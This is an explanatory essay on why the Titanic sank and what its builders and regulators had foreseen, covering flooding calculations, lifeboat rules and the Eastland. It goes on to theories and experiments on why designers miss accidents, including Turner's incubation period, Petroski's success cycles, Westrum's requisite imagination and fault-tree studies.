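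Taller bulkheads probably would not have saved the ship. Wilding told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that raising them all to D deck would not have been enough. Raising them to C deck might have been, provided that boiler room 4 was undamaged, but he believed it had been damaged. Mark Chirnside's *Would Higher Watertight Bulkheads Have Saved Titanic?* quotes what Wilding said in a later court case: with damage in boiler room 4, a bulkhead "might have been extended to the funnel top" and the ship would still have sunk. The owners still altered the *Titanic*'s sister ship, the *Olympic*, raising the bulkhead between boiler rooms 5 and 4 to just under B deck. In theory, the *Olympic* could then float with its first six compartments flooded, and so survive the damage that sank the *Titanic*.

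### Twelve square feet

Newspapers at the time described a long gash in the side of the ship, but Wilding didn't believe there was one. He estimated that about 16,000 tons of water had entered the five compartments in around 40 minutes, through holes about 25 feet below the surface. From these figures he calculated that the holes had a total area of only about 12 square feet, which is smaller than most doors.

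His estimate is easy to check. Water comes through a hole at a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 feet per second per second) and h is the *head*, the difference in height between the water outside and the water inside. For a head of 25 feet:

√(2 × 32.2 × 25) = √1,610 ≈ 40 feet per second

At this speed, 12 square feet of holes let in 480 cubic feet of water each second. A ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet, so this is roughly 820 tons a minute. Over 40 minutes it would total about 33,000 tons, twice Wilding's figure.

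But the head doesn't stay at 25 feet, because the water rising inside the ship pushes back against the water coming in. If the head falls in proportion to the amount of water already inside, and reaches zero when the compartments are full, the inflow slows steadily from 40 feet per second to nothing. The average speed is then half the starting speed, which halves the total to about 16,500 tons, close to Wilding's 16,000. Titanicology's *Somewhere About 12 Square Feet* works backwards from his figures and gets 11.67 square feet. It also finds that the ship's slow movement forward after the collision would have added only about 5.5 per cent to the initial flow.

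These checks confirm Wilding's arithmetic, but not that the water came in at that rate. He took the 40 minutes from witnesses who were not focused on the time. The simple formula also leaves out the narrowing of water as it passes through a sharp-edged opening, which often reduces the flow to about 60 per cent of the ideal. With that correction, the holes would have to total about 20 square feet to let in the same amount of water, still a tiny area for a ship of this size.

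The transcript gives the length of the damage, from the first hole to the last, as about 500 feet, which can't be right. It gives the average width of a continuous hole over that length as three-quarters of an inch. A slit that wide would have an area of 31 square feet if it were 500 feet long, and 12.5 square feet if it were 200 feet long. A few sentences later, Wilding describes a hole "three-quarters of an inch wide and 200 feet long", so 500 is probably a slip for 200, by him or by the person taking notes. He described the slit only to show how absurd the idea was. He thought the real damage was a series of separate holes, perhaps because pieces of ice punctured the hull and then broke off.

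Other estimates of the length are somewhat above 200 feet but well below 500. The *Ship-Iceberg Collision Incident Report* (2022) lists intermittent gashes over 300 feet. Tim Maltin's *The iceberg ripped a 300-foot gash along the side of the ship* (2019) calls the continuous gash a myth and puts the damage in five main places.

### What the wreck shows

In 2022 the mapping company Magellan photographed the wreck and made a full-size digital model from the 715,000 images. Anthony Geffen, the film-maker behind the project, blamed the sinking on punctures the size of a sheet of A4 paper, according to *Titanic 'might have been saved' if it hit iceberg head-on* (Shehadi, 2025).

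The paper-sized holes come from a computer simulation made for the same documentary by a team under Jeom-Kee Paik at University College London. The scan didn't find them. The Jerusalem Post explains that the damage isn't visible because the lower part of the bow is buried in sediment. Heise online's *Current research reveals new details about the sinking of the Titanic* reports that the simulated ship only grazed the iceberg and had small holes in six compartments. LBC's *Scan reveals Titanic's final hours in ground-breaking discovery* quotes Simon Benson, a naval architect at Newcastle University, who said the trouble was that the holes were spread over "a long length of the ship".

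This agrees well with what Wilding said in 1912. A sheet of A4 is about two-thirds of a square foot, so his 12 square feet would be about 18 sheets. Benson also told ABC News (2025) that the glancing contact in the simulation lasted 6.3 seconds. A ship moving at 22 knots covers about 235 feet in that time, which again fits 200 feet much better than 500. But the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because much of what is known about the flooding comes from the same witnesses, and the simulation's starting assumptions may depend on their accounts too.

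The rate of flooding is less settled. BGR's *The Titanic's Final Moments Have Been Recreated With Supercomputer Precision* describes a simulation study from the end of 2025 that put the inflow at 138 to 243 tons a minute in the first hour. Wilding's figures imply an average of 400 tons a minute over 40 minutes. Part of the gap may be because the study covers a longer period, since the flow slows as the compartments fill. But even if no more water had entered between 40 minutes and an hour, his 16,000 tons would average 267 tons a minute over the hour, which is still above the study's range, so he may have overestimated. The pumps could not have kept up at either rate. The study put their capacity at about 11.4 tons a minute, less than a tenth of its lowest estimate of the inflow.

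### If the ship had hit the iceberg head-on

Wilding told the inquiry he was "quite sure" the ship would have been saved if it had driven straight into the iceberg, even though the blow would have been harder. He said the bow would have crumpled for 80 or perhaps 100 feet, killing nearly everyone in that part of the ship, mostly off-duty firemen (the men who fed the boilers) in their quarters. But he expected the damage to stop within the first two compartments and the passengers to reach port.

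Mersey wondered whether such a sudden stop would have thrown everyone out of bed. Wilding thought it wouldn't, because crushing that much steel takes time. He said the pressure would last perhaps three to five seconds, which is about right. A ship that slows steadily from 22½ knots (38 feet per second) to a stop over 100 feet takes just over five seconds. Its average deceleration is a little under a quarter of gravity, similar to that of a car braking fairly firmly.

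He also had a precedent in the liner *Arizona*, which about 34 years earlier, by his recollection, had run bow-first into an iceberg at speed, crumpled in the same way and come safely into port. This shows that a ship can survive such a collision, but the *Arizona* was much smaller than the *Titanic* and so had much less momentum to lose.

Wilding's certainty alone shouldn't count for much. He worked for the builders, and a ship that could survive a direct hit reflected well on them. Earlier the same day he had told the court that, based on a rough calculation, he felt "quite sure" the *Titanic* had not broken in two as it sank. Some witnesses had correctly said that it did. *The Break-up of Titanic* (Mengot and Woytowich, 2009) notes that the discovery of the wreck in 1985 confirmed that the ship broke near the surface.

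The 2025 simulation study supports Wilding's conclusion but suggests a smaller safety margin. BGR reports that the simulated head-on collision flooded four compartments, where he had expected two, and that the ship would most likely have stayed afloat. If these were the first four, the ship would have been at the limit the inquiry gave. If the shock had also loosened rivets further back, a leak in one more compartment could have sunk it.

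Still, Murdoch's order to turn was not foolish. Mersey asked whether it had been an error of judgement, and Wilding replied that it was very difficult to pass judgement on what goes through an officer's mind. Anyone who sees an iceberg ahead will try to miss it, and Murdoch could not have known that he would nearly succeed. The ship was lost because its protection depended much more on where the damage was than on how hard the blow was. It could probably have survived a violent collision at the bow, but it could not survive a light scrape along five compartments.

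### The inquiry's verdict

The court formally blamed the crew's handling of the ship. *Report of a Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Attending the Foundering* (Mersey, 1912) attributed the loss to a collision with an iceberg, "brought about by the excessive speed" of the ship.

Mersey treated the design separately, and accepted that more subdivision would probably have kept the ship afloat longer. But the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for shipping, could insist on only four watertight bulkheads, which he considered quite inadequate. It could examine a ship's subdivision further only if the owner invited it to, and in 18 years owners had done so 103 times. Wilding said his firm had not submitted its two-compartment plans to the Board. Mersey wanted the Board to have the power to see the designs of all passenger steamers early on and to order changes.

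The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* finds that the builders had made an efficient ship for "the contingencies which she was intended to meet". The calculations support this finding, since the *Titanic* could survive the accident it was designed for and a good deal more. But the builders had chosen those contingencies themselves, and no law required them to include a long scrape along the side.

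## Had anyone imagined the accident that sank it?

The builders' calculations did not cover a long scrape along the side. Such an accident was an *unimagined scenario* if nobody responsible for the design had thought of it, and a *discounted scenario* if they had thought of it and left it out. People discount a scenario because they think it too unlikely, because guarding against it would cost too much, or because no rule requires them to.

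Whether the *Titanic* deserves to be the standard example of an unimagined scenario depends on how precisely one describes the accident. By 1912 many people had imagined a liner hitting an iceberg, and a few had written about a liner sinking with too few lifeboats. Engineers had built ships that could survive a long opening in the side. It is much harder to find anyone who had imagined a scrape that people hardly felt but that opened five compartments to the sea, through holes totaling about 12 square feet.

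### What Captain Smith said

The best-known evidence that the accident was unimagined is a remark by Edward Smith, the *Titanic*'s captain. In 1907, after taking the new liner *Adriatic* to New York, he reportedly told the press, "I cannot imagine any condition which could cause a ship to founder." The New York Times printed the remark on 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking.

Chirnside reports in *Captain Smith's Titanic Quote* that researchers have since found printed versions of the remark from 1907 to 1909, so nobody made it up after the disaster. All the versions are second-hand, and the early ones are more cautious than the famous one, in which Smith says modern shipbuilding "has gone beyond that". In the earlier one, he says it has only reduced the danger "to a minimum" and adds, "I will not assert that she is unsinkable".

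Titanic Officers' *Captain E.J. Smith* reprints the 1909 version, which is about the *Adriatic*. Smith was confident that, whatever the accident, the ship would float long enough for everyone on board to be saved. The *Titanic* floated for two hours and 40 minutes, but about 1,500 of the 2,201 people on board died because the boats could not hold them all and no other ship reached them in time. Smith was a captain talking about a different ship, so his remark is poor evidence of what the *Titanic*'s designers had considered.

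His confidence had some basis. The *Arizona* had survived hitting an iceberg head-on, which encouraged people to think of iron liners as unsinkable. But the liner *Pacific* had vanished in the Atlantic in 1856, and many people presumed ice had sunk it.

### The "standard accident"

The two-compartment rule is better evidence, because the builders wrote it. Wilding discussed it in a later American court case (Limitation of Liability Hearings, *Deposition of Edward Wilding, contd*). The rule was meant for a collision such as another ship cutting a large hole in the side, which he called the "standard accident". When a lawyer suggested that the regulations were based on everyday events rather than unusual ones, Wilding replied that "one can't anticipate unusual events".

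Wilding also described the standard accident as "the most serious probable accident". The word "probable" suggests that the firm chose it by likelihood and may have imagined worse accidents, although his earlier statement sounds like an admission that nobody had.

The builders had even allowed for one kind of ice, though not for icebergs. They strengthened the bow partly to push through harbour ice three or four inches thick, which was common in New York in winter. Alexander Carlisle, the firm's general manager during the early design work, said in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Alexander Carlisle, cont*, "We build ships to float, not either to hit icebergs or hit rocks." He added that, unfortunately, ships did hit them. He talked like someone who had thought of the accident but didn't regard it as part of his job.

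### Earlier ships, and two writers

Fifty years earlier, a ship had survived a much bigger hole. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had a second hull about two feet inside the first, and bulkheads running both across and along the ship. In August 1862 it struck a rock near New York, which tore a hole 83 feet long and 9 feet wide in the outer hull. The hole's area was up to about 750 square feet, some 60 times Wilding's estimate for the *Titanic*. The inner hull stayed dry, and the ship reached port with a slight list.

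Cunard's *Mauretania* and *Lusitania*, which entered service in 1907, were protected differently, by watertight coal bunkers along both sides. A hole in the side would flood a bunker and leave the boiler room behind it dry. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Edward Wilding, cont* explains that the Admiralty liked this plan for any liner it might use as a cruiser in wartime, because of the risk from torpedoes and gunfire. So the designers of the *Titanic*'s main rivals had planned for holes in the side, but with war in mind.

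Fiction writers had imagined much of the rest. In 1886 the journalist W. T. Stead, who later died on the *Titanic*, published a story about a liner that sinks after a collision in the Atlantic, drowning many people because it has too few boats. In another of his stories, from 1892, a ship hits an iceberg and a White Star liner rescues the survivors. Morgan Robertson's novella *Futility* (1898) is about a huge liner called the *Titan* that hits an iceberg and sinks. The ship can float with nine of its 19 compartments flooded, and because no known accident could flood so many, it carries as few boats as the law allows.

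These stories show that the sinking and the shortage of lifeboats were easy to imagine. They are much weaker evidence that anyone had imagined how the hull failed. Robertson's ship runs up onto the ice and falls on its side, which is not what happened to the *Titanic*.

### Too unlikely to plan for

The people running the ships had thought about hitting an iceberg, and they believed a good lookout would prevent it. For at least 25 years, liners near ice at night had kept their course and speed in clear weather and relied on the lookout. Lord Mersey accepted evidence that no casualties had resulted. He blamed the practice on competition and passengers' wish for fast crossings.

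In *Action That Should Have Been taken*, part of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, the Commissioner found that Smith had made "a very grievous mistake" but had not been negligent, since other skilled captains would have done the same. He then warned, in his best-known sentence, that the same mistake "would without doubt be negligence in any similar case in the future". He was referring to speed and course near ice, so the sentence shouldn't be read as a verdict on the ship's design.

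Testimony from Charles Lightoller, the ship's second officer, suggested that the collision itself had been very unlikely. He told the inquiry that there had been no moon, and that without wind or swell, no waves broke against the iceberg to make it visible. He said such a combination would not occur again "once in 100 years". Mersey pointed out that moonless nights are common. Lightoller was also explaining the collision after the fact and had an obvious interest in showing that it was bad luck.

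### Safer designs with dangers of their own

Engineers already knew how to protect a ship's sides, but Harland and Wolff didn't do it, partly because of the cost. Wilding also argued that each alternative could make some other accident worse.

Edward Wilding gave two main objections to watertight bunkers like the *Mauretania*'s in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Edward Wilding, recalled*. The crew takes coal out through watertight doors, which stay open whenever the ship is steaming, and coal dust can stop them from closing. If water fills the bunkers on only one side, the ship leans so far that the crew can't lower the boats on the other side. He later told the inquiry that a rip 300 to 400 feet long in the middle of such a ship would probably capsize it.

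Mersey's advisers thought these bunkers would have saved the *Titanic*. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Effect of Additional Subdivision on Flotation* concludes that the ship would have stayed afloat with a list, which the crew could have corrected by letting water into suitable tanks. But Wilding told the American court that, as far as he could calculate, the ship would have "turned turtle within a quarter of an hour". His firm was being asked why it had not used the design, so he had a reason to find fault with it. Still, the danger was real. When a German submarine torpedoed the *Lusitania* in 1915, the ship quickly leaned to one side, which made many of the boats useless, and it sank in 18 minutes. Torpedo damage is very different from a scrape, so the *Lusitania*'s sinking doesn't show who was right about the *Titanic*.

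A watertight deck has a similar drawback. A deck near the waterline at the bow stops water that enters below it from rising any higher, and Wilding agreed that this might have saved the *Titanic*. But if a collision makes a hole above the deck, water collects on top of it with air trapped underneath, and the ship becomes top-heavy and can roll over. He said this had happened to HMS *Victoria*, a battleship lost off Syria in 1893, and that accidents of this kind were just as likely as the one that sank the *Titanic*.

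Putting the watertight deck higher, at the top of the bulkheads, reduces this danger. Mersey's advisers found that it would have kept the *Titanic* afloat if boiler room 4 was undamaged. Wilding's objections to this design were more practical. The deck needed large openings for the boilers and cargo, and a watertight deck at that height would make much of the ship useless for passengers or crew. Mersey asked whether a ship too safe to make money would ever go to sea, and Wilding answered that "her type ceases to be built altogether".

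Raising the bulkheads to C deck would have conflicted with another safety rule. The Board of Trade required exits from the third-class dining rooms and the crew's quarters, and the higher bulkheads would have obstructed them. Wilding thought designers could solve this if the Board changed its requirements.

The inner hull is the hardest omission to excuse. In a 1912 press report on Papers Past, Wilding objected that it takes up useful space and that the gap between the hulls is hard to inspect for corrosion, but neither problem could capsize a ship. After his firm added an inner hull to the *Olympic*, he told the American court that the work had not changed the ship's outside, decks or bulkheads. He had no doubt that an inner hull would have kept the *Titanic* afloat.

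No rule required the builders to plan for a long opening in the side, and the owners hadn't asked them to. According to Wilding, J. Bruce Ismay, the chairman of the White Star Line, looked at the flooding plan and asked only whether the ship would float with any two compartments flooded. The lack of a rule can't fully explain the builders' choice, because they had exceeded the official standards in other ways. This kind of damage looks like a discounted scenario. Engineers had known about it for half a century, but the builders apparently thought it too improbable to justify the lost space and expense.

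### Why there were so few lifeboats

Official committees had imagined the shortage of lifeboats and had been discussing it since the 1880s. *Board of Trade's Administration*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, reports that a committee warned in 1886 that the law required a ship carrying 1,200 people to have boats for only 216 of them. The next year, a parliamentary committee said the law should make ships carry enough boats and other equipment to save everyone in moderate weather.

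New rules followed, and in 1894 the Board issued a table that set the number of boats by the ship's tonnage, a measure of its size, rather than by the number of people on board. The table's top category, "10,000 and upwards", required 16 boats with a total volume of 5,500 cubic feet. The largest emigrant steamer then afloat was just under 13,000 tons. The *Titanic* was 46,328 tons, but the table still required only 16 boats.

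Emigrant ships had to carry three-quarters more boat or raft space than the table required, which brought the *Titanic*'s minimum to 9,625 cubic feet, or room for 962 people at 10 cubic feet each. Its lifeboats had room for 1,178 people, more than the law required but only about half the number on board that night and a third of the 3,547 the ship could legally carry.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser until 1911, had considered extending the table and decided against it. He gave his reasons in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers*:

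- The Atlantic passenger trade had an excellent safety record, and newer ships were stronger and better divided into compartments.
- Agreed routes made collisions less likely, and wireless made it easier to call for help.
- Sixteen boats, plus the extra ones, were as many as a crew could launch quickly without crowding the deck.
- More boats would need more crew, who would otherwise have nothing to do.
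- Owners were already providing more boats than the law required.

All of these are reasons for discounting a disaster he had thought about. After the sinking, he told the inquiry that he still would not extend the table, and that fewer boats might have saved more people because the crew would have taken more care to fill them. According to the West Coast Times' *The Titanic Inquiry* (1912), he thought the disaster had taught no lessons because it was so extraordinary.

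Mersey found Chalmers's reasons strong but did not think they justified leaving the table unchanged for so long. Chalmers was partly right about launching. Many boats left with empty seats, and the crew ran out of time to launch the last two of the 20 properly, so more boats alone might have saved fewer people than their capacity suggests. But that is a reason to add training and crew along with boats. It does not justify a plan that left at least a thousand people without a seat even if every boat was full.

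### Ferries to another ship

The plan made more sense to people who expected lifeboats to ferry passengers to a rescue ship. The 1886 committee had said that boats in mid-ocean were of little use unless help was near. If the damaged ship stays afloat until another arrives, a few boats can go back and forth between them. This worked in January 1909, when the White Star liner *Republic* collided with another ship in fog. The *Republic* called for help by wireless and stayed afloat for more than a day, long enough for boats to carry everyone who had survived the collision to safety.

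On this view, the bulkheads were the main lifesaving equipment. Wilding said his firm would much rather improve a ship's ability to float after damage than add boats. When Mersey suggested that a ship certain to float would need no boats, Wilding replied, "Except for collecting passengers from other ships." Rule 12 encouraged the same thinking by letting a ship with good watertight compartments carry half the usual number of extra boats, though the *Titanic*'s owners never applied for this reduction.

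Boats matter most when the bulkheads have failed, but a rule that lets bulkheads substitute for boats takes boats away from the ships that rely most on their bulkheads. On the night of the sinking, the first rescue ship, the *Carpathia*, arrived at about 4 a.m., more than an hour and a half too late for the ferry plan. A week later Ismay conceded, in a statement in Papers Past's *Loss of the Titanic*, that owners had relied too much on watertight compartments and wireless.

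### The warnings just before the sinking

In February 1911, after questions in Parliament, the Board asked its officers to draft a larger scale of lifeboat requirements. The most demanding draft, by the ship surveyor William Archer, would have required enough seats for everyone on board the *Titanic* the night it sank. But Archer also wanted to let owners carry fewer boats if their ships had better bulkheads, and with that reduction his scale would have provided for only 1,750 people.

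The Board passed the question to an advisory committee, which reported in July 1911. In the House of Commons in May 1912, a critic complained that the committee had advised 24 boats under davits (the cranes that lower them) for ships of 45,000 tons, and that the Board had done nothing about it (Hansard, 1912). The delay may have mattered less than the critic implied, because Carlisle, who had signed the committee's report, agreed at the inquiry that its conditions would have let the *Titanic* carry fewer boats than it did.

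Carlisle, often remembered as the man who tried to get more boats, probably did think there were too few, but the evidence that he clearly warned the owners is weak. He ordered davits that could each handle four boats, enough for 64 in all. According to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, he said he had told both the committee and the owners that the ship needed 48. But he testified that his two meetings with the owners dealt with the davits, not the number of boats, and that the second, which lasted four hours, spent five or ten minutes on the subject. In a later deposition in the Limitation of Liability Hearings, he said he had not formed a conclusion about the number. By the time of the inquiry, he also had a financial interest in the company that made the davits.

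### What changed after 1912

Harland and Wolff gave the *Olympic* its inner hull, higher bulkheads and many more lifeboats. According to a summary in Papers Past, Mersey's recommendations included lifeboats for the number of people carried and wireless operators on duty day and night. In January 1914 an international conference in London agreed the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which covered lifeboats for everyone, wireless watches and watertight compartments. The First World War kept it from coming fully into force. The convention also made the search for icebergs permanent. American ships had begun patrolling after the disaster, and the International Ice Patrol still does this work.

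The new measures worked well against a repeat of the *Titanic*'s accident but less reliably against other kinds. The *Titanic*'s other sister ship, the *Britannic*, also had an inner hull and higher bulkheads, but in 1916, while serving as a hospital ship, it hit a mine and sank in under an hour. The explosion jammed some of the watertight doors open, and water came in through portholes that the staff had opened to air the wards. Nearly everyone survived, partly because the ship had enough lifeboats.

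### The *Eastland*

Lifeboats are heavy, and they sit at the top of a ship. Carlisle had told the inquiry that enough weight on the boat deck could roll a ship over, though he thought ballast, extra weight low in the hull, could correct this. On 24 July 1915 the *Eastland*, an excursion steamer, rolled over beside its dock in Chicago with more than 2,500 people on board, and 844 of them died. Three weeks earlier its owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts, weighing about 15 tons, to the upper decks.

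The historian George Hilton, in *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995), argued that this extra weight finally made the ship capsize, and he traced the weight to the demand for lifeboats after 1912. But he didn't treat the boats as the only cause. The *Eastland* had been unstable for years and had nearly capsized in 1904, and its owners had recently laid concrete on some of its floors. Others give more importance to the crowd and the crew's handling of the ballast, and in 1935 an American appeals court blamed the engineer for not filling the ballast tanks properly. The passengers would have weighed roughly ten times as much as the new boats and rafts, so the added equipment could have been decisive only because the ship was already so close to rolling over.

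Someone had imagined this accident too. While Congress was debating the new lifeboat requirements, the manager of a Great Lakes shipping company warned that some lake steamers would turn over if they had to carry the extra weight on their upper decks.

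## Why do designers miss accidents that later happen?

People warned beforehand about the *Titanic*'s lifeboat shortage and the *Eastland*'s top-heaviness, but the warnings did not change the ships. The British sociologist Barry Turner blamed such failures on shared beliefs that stop people from recognising a warning. The American engineer Henry Petroski blamed long runs of success. Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, thought that some organisations are much better than others at imagining trouble. Psychologists have also tested whether people notice what a list of dangers leaves out.

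### Warnings that nobody adds up

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three disasters. At Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, most of them children. At Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968, an express train hit a road transporter on a level crossing. In 1973, a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man killed about 50 people. Turner found common features, including rigid beliefs within organisations, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and "decoy phenomena", which are visible problems that distract people from a worse one.

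The crossing at Hixon had automatic barriers, and a train could arrive 24 seconds after the warning began. That was enough time for a car, but the haulage firm's transporter was 148 feet long and moving at about two miles an hour, so it needed about 50 seconds to travel its own length. The firm had written to the railway after a near miss at another automatic crossing in 1966, but the railway dismissed the complaint.

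At Aberfan, local people worried mostly about the finest, wettest waste on the colliery's heap. The colliery stopped tipping it there, which seemed to deal with the danger, but the whole heap was unstable, partly because it stood on a spring.

Turner developed the idea in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). In his account, people start with shared beliefs about what is dangerous and take the accepted precautions. During what he called the *incubation period*, events that contradict those beliefs pile up without anyone noticing or understanding them. Eventually something happens that nobody can ignore, such as a train reaching the crossing, and people then revise their beliefs and rules. People's beliefs determine what they count as a warning. If managers think of waste heaps as a nuisance, they will treat a letter about one as a complaint about a nuisance.

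On this account, the relevant information often exists, but it is scattered among people and organisations that don't put it together. More imagination wouldn't help designers much if the crucial information never reached them.

Turner's evidence is weaker because the people who wrote the inquiry reports already knew what had happened. Decisions and Designs, Inc.'s *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977) summarises experiments in which people exaggerated how predictable past events had been. Once they knew the outcome, they found it almost impossible to recover their earlier uncertainty. An investigator can therefore pick out the one important letter much more easily than the official who received it along with hundreds of others. Studying only disasters also can't show how many organisations hold wrong beliefs and ignore complaints for years without a disaster.

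The same progress report describes experiments by Shaklee and Fischhoff, who found that people stop looking for causes once they have one that adequately explains an event, and treat other possible causes as unnecessary. This may partly explain why organisations miss the next accident even after a thorough investigation of the last one.

### Success as a bad teacher

In an essay for NASA's magazine *ASK* and in *Success Through Failure* (2006), Petroski supposes that the *Titanic* had never hit an iceberg. Years of safe crossings would have strengthened its reputation, and competitors would have copied it. He expects they would have built larger and cheaper ships with lighter hulls and fewer lifeboats, until one of them hit an iceberg. The weakness would have been there all along, but each safe voyage would have looked like evidence that the design was sound.

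The part about lifeboats is doubtful, since British officials were already drafting higher requirements in 1911. The inner hull is a better example. Most later liners lacked the inner hull that the *Great Eastern* had, and decades of mostly safe crossings gave builders little reason to bring it back. But the *Great Eastern* also lost a lot of money, so builders had reasons besides overconfidence not to copy it.

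Petroski's main example is the suspension bridge. By the mid-nineteenth century, wind had destroyed many of these bridges, and British engineers concluded that they were unsuitable for railways. John Roebling, a German-born American engineer, studied the failures instead. He used heavy decks that wind could not easily move, trusses (stiff frameworks) to limit bending, and diagonal cables called stays to steady the deck. His bridge at Niagara carried trains from the 1850s, and his Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883.

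Later engineers treated the Brooklyn Bridge as a success to imitate, but over the next half century they dropped these protections from their own designs. The Williamsburg Bridge (1903) had no stays but kept a very deep truss. The George Washington Bridge (1931) had neither stays nor a stiffening truss, and its 3,500-foot main span was almost double the previous record. It stood firm because its deck and cables were so massive. Designers admired its slender look and began building slender bridges without that mass. In 1939 the decks of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine began to move in the wind. Engineers disagreed about the cause, and Petroski writes that nobody seems to have feared a collapse.

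The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in 1940. Its 2,800-foot main span was far from a record, but the deck was only 39 feet wide and its side girders only eight feet deep. The deck rose and fell in the wind for four months. Then, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, it began to twist, and within hours it fell. The designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of a much stronger wind, but not for the way a twisting deck changes the airflow around it, which makes the wind twist it further. This effect is too small to matter on a heavy bridge, but Tacoma Narrows was light and narrow enough for it to destroy the deck.

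Roebling had known that wind was the main danger to a light deck, so Tacoma Narrows wasn't quite an unimagined scenario. Engineers forgot the danger partly because his precautions had worked. Northwestern Engineering (2012), in a report on a lecture by Petroski, adds that designers pared the bridge down partly to save money. They probably thought this was safe because earlier designs had succeeded.

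The theory is less convincing as a way of predicting accidents. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out that major bridge failures had occurred about 30 years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970. Five dates chosen from a long history of bridge failures are very weak evidence of a cycle, though Petroski took the pattern seriously. In 2006 he suggested that cable-stayed bridges might be repeating the history of suspension bridges, because engineers kept making them longer while still struggling to control how their cables moved in the wind. The theory gives engineers a reason to check which old precautions a new design has dropped, but they can't use it to predict when, or whether, the design will fail.

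### Organisations that look for trouble

In *Cultures with Requisite Imagination*, Westrum (1993) addressed the differences between organisations. Requisite imagination is the ability to think of what could go wrong in time to do something about it. Adamski and Westrum (2003) called it "the fine art of anticipating what might go wrong".

Westrum connected this capacity to how organisations handle information. Managers in organisations he called pathological punish people who bring bad news. Managers in bureaucratic ones may listen, but usually no one acts on news that falls outside every department's responsibilities. Managers in generative ones seek out bad news and train people to report it. An engineer in any of the three may be able to imagine an accident, but in a pathological organisation it is safer to keep quiet about it.

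Babcock & Wilcox had engineers who could imagine the accident at Three Mile Island and had proposed a warning. The firm also had Michelson's memo, but it handled both badly.

Explaining accidents by a lack of imagination can easily become circular, because the accident may be the only evidence that the organisation lacked imagination. A fair test would rate organisations on imagination first and compare their accident records afterwards.

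### Out of sight, out of mind

Engineers often record what could go wrong in a *fault tree*. An unwanted event is at the top, and its possible causes branch out below it into more specific causes. If any one of several rare causes is enough to produce the event, their probabilities roughly add up. If the event requires two independent causes together, their probabilities multiply.

In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree. Their full tree for a car that fails to start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems".

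Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment in which college students considered 100 occasions on which a car's failure to start delayed a trip by at least a minute. The students estimated how many were due to each branch of a tree of possible causes. One group saw the full tree, and two others saw trees with three branches removed. The psychologists told all three groups that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. They later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

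Anyone who noticed the gaps should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". For example, students with the full tree attributed 19.5 per cent of failures to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to other problems. Students whose tree lacked the first three should therefore have put 46.8 per cent under other problems, but they put 14 per cent there.

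| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Among students who saw the first pruned tree, for instance, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent. In a second study, people with pruned trees also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

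Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. With the same branches missing, they moved about 41 per cent of the share they should have moved, while the students moved only 16 per cent. There were so few mechanics that some of this difference could be chance. Even though they repaired cars for a living, the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing.

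The right-hand column comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns, so it measures consistency between groups rather than accuracy. Those estimates were also biased. People gave a cause more weight when its branch was split in two, according to Decisions and Designs, Inc., though adding detail to the branches made little difference. People seem to give a cause a larger share partly because it is named, so the full tree may have made "all other problems" look too small.

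Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. People might fail to think of the missing causes, they might put them under a remaining branch, or they might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The experiment supported the first two reasons but not the third. So people who seem to have forgotten a cause have sometimes just put it under another branch. For example, a bad cable between the battery and the starter motor could reasonably go under the battery branch or the starter branch.

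None of these people drew up the tree themselves, so the experiments are more direct evidence about reviewers than about designers. A reviewer who receives an incomplete list will probably think it more complete than it is. Reviewers might judge better if they wrote down every cause they could remember before looking at the list. But when Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff tried something similar with estimates of how many things belong to a category, the estimates improved in one task and did not change in another.

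Experts can also be overconfident in their numerical estimates. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but all seven ranges missed it. Because the engineers were judging the same embankment, they may have shared a mistaken assumption, so the result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than seven independent failures would be.

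### Risk calculations and the accidents they leave out

*Probabilistic risk assessment* uses fault trees to calculate the risk of a whole plant. Analysts list events that could start an accident, work out what follows if each safeguard works or fails, and estimate the probabilities. Suppose a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years, the main pump then fails one time in 100, and the backup pump fails one time in 50. If these are independent, all three happen together once in five million years. The analysts do this for every scenario on the list and add up the results:

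calculated frequency = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

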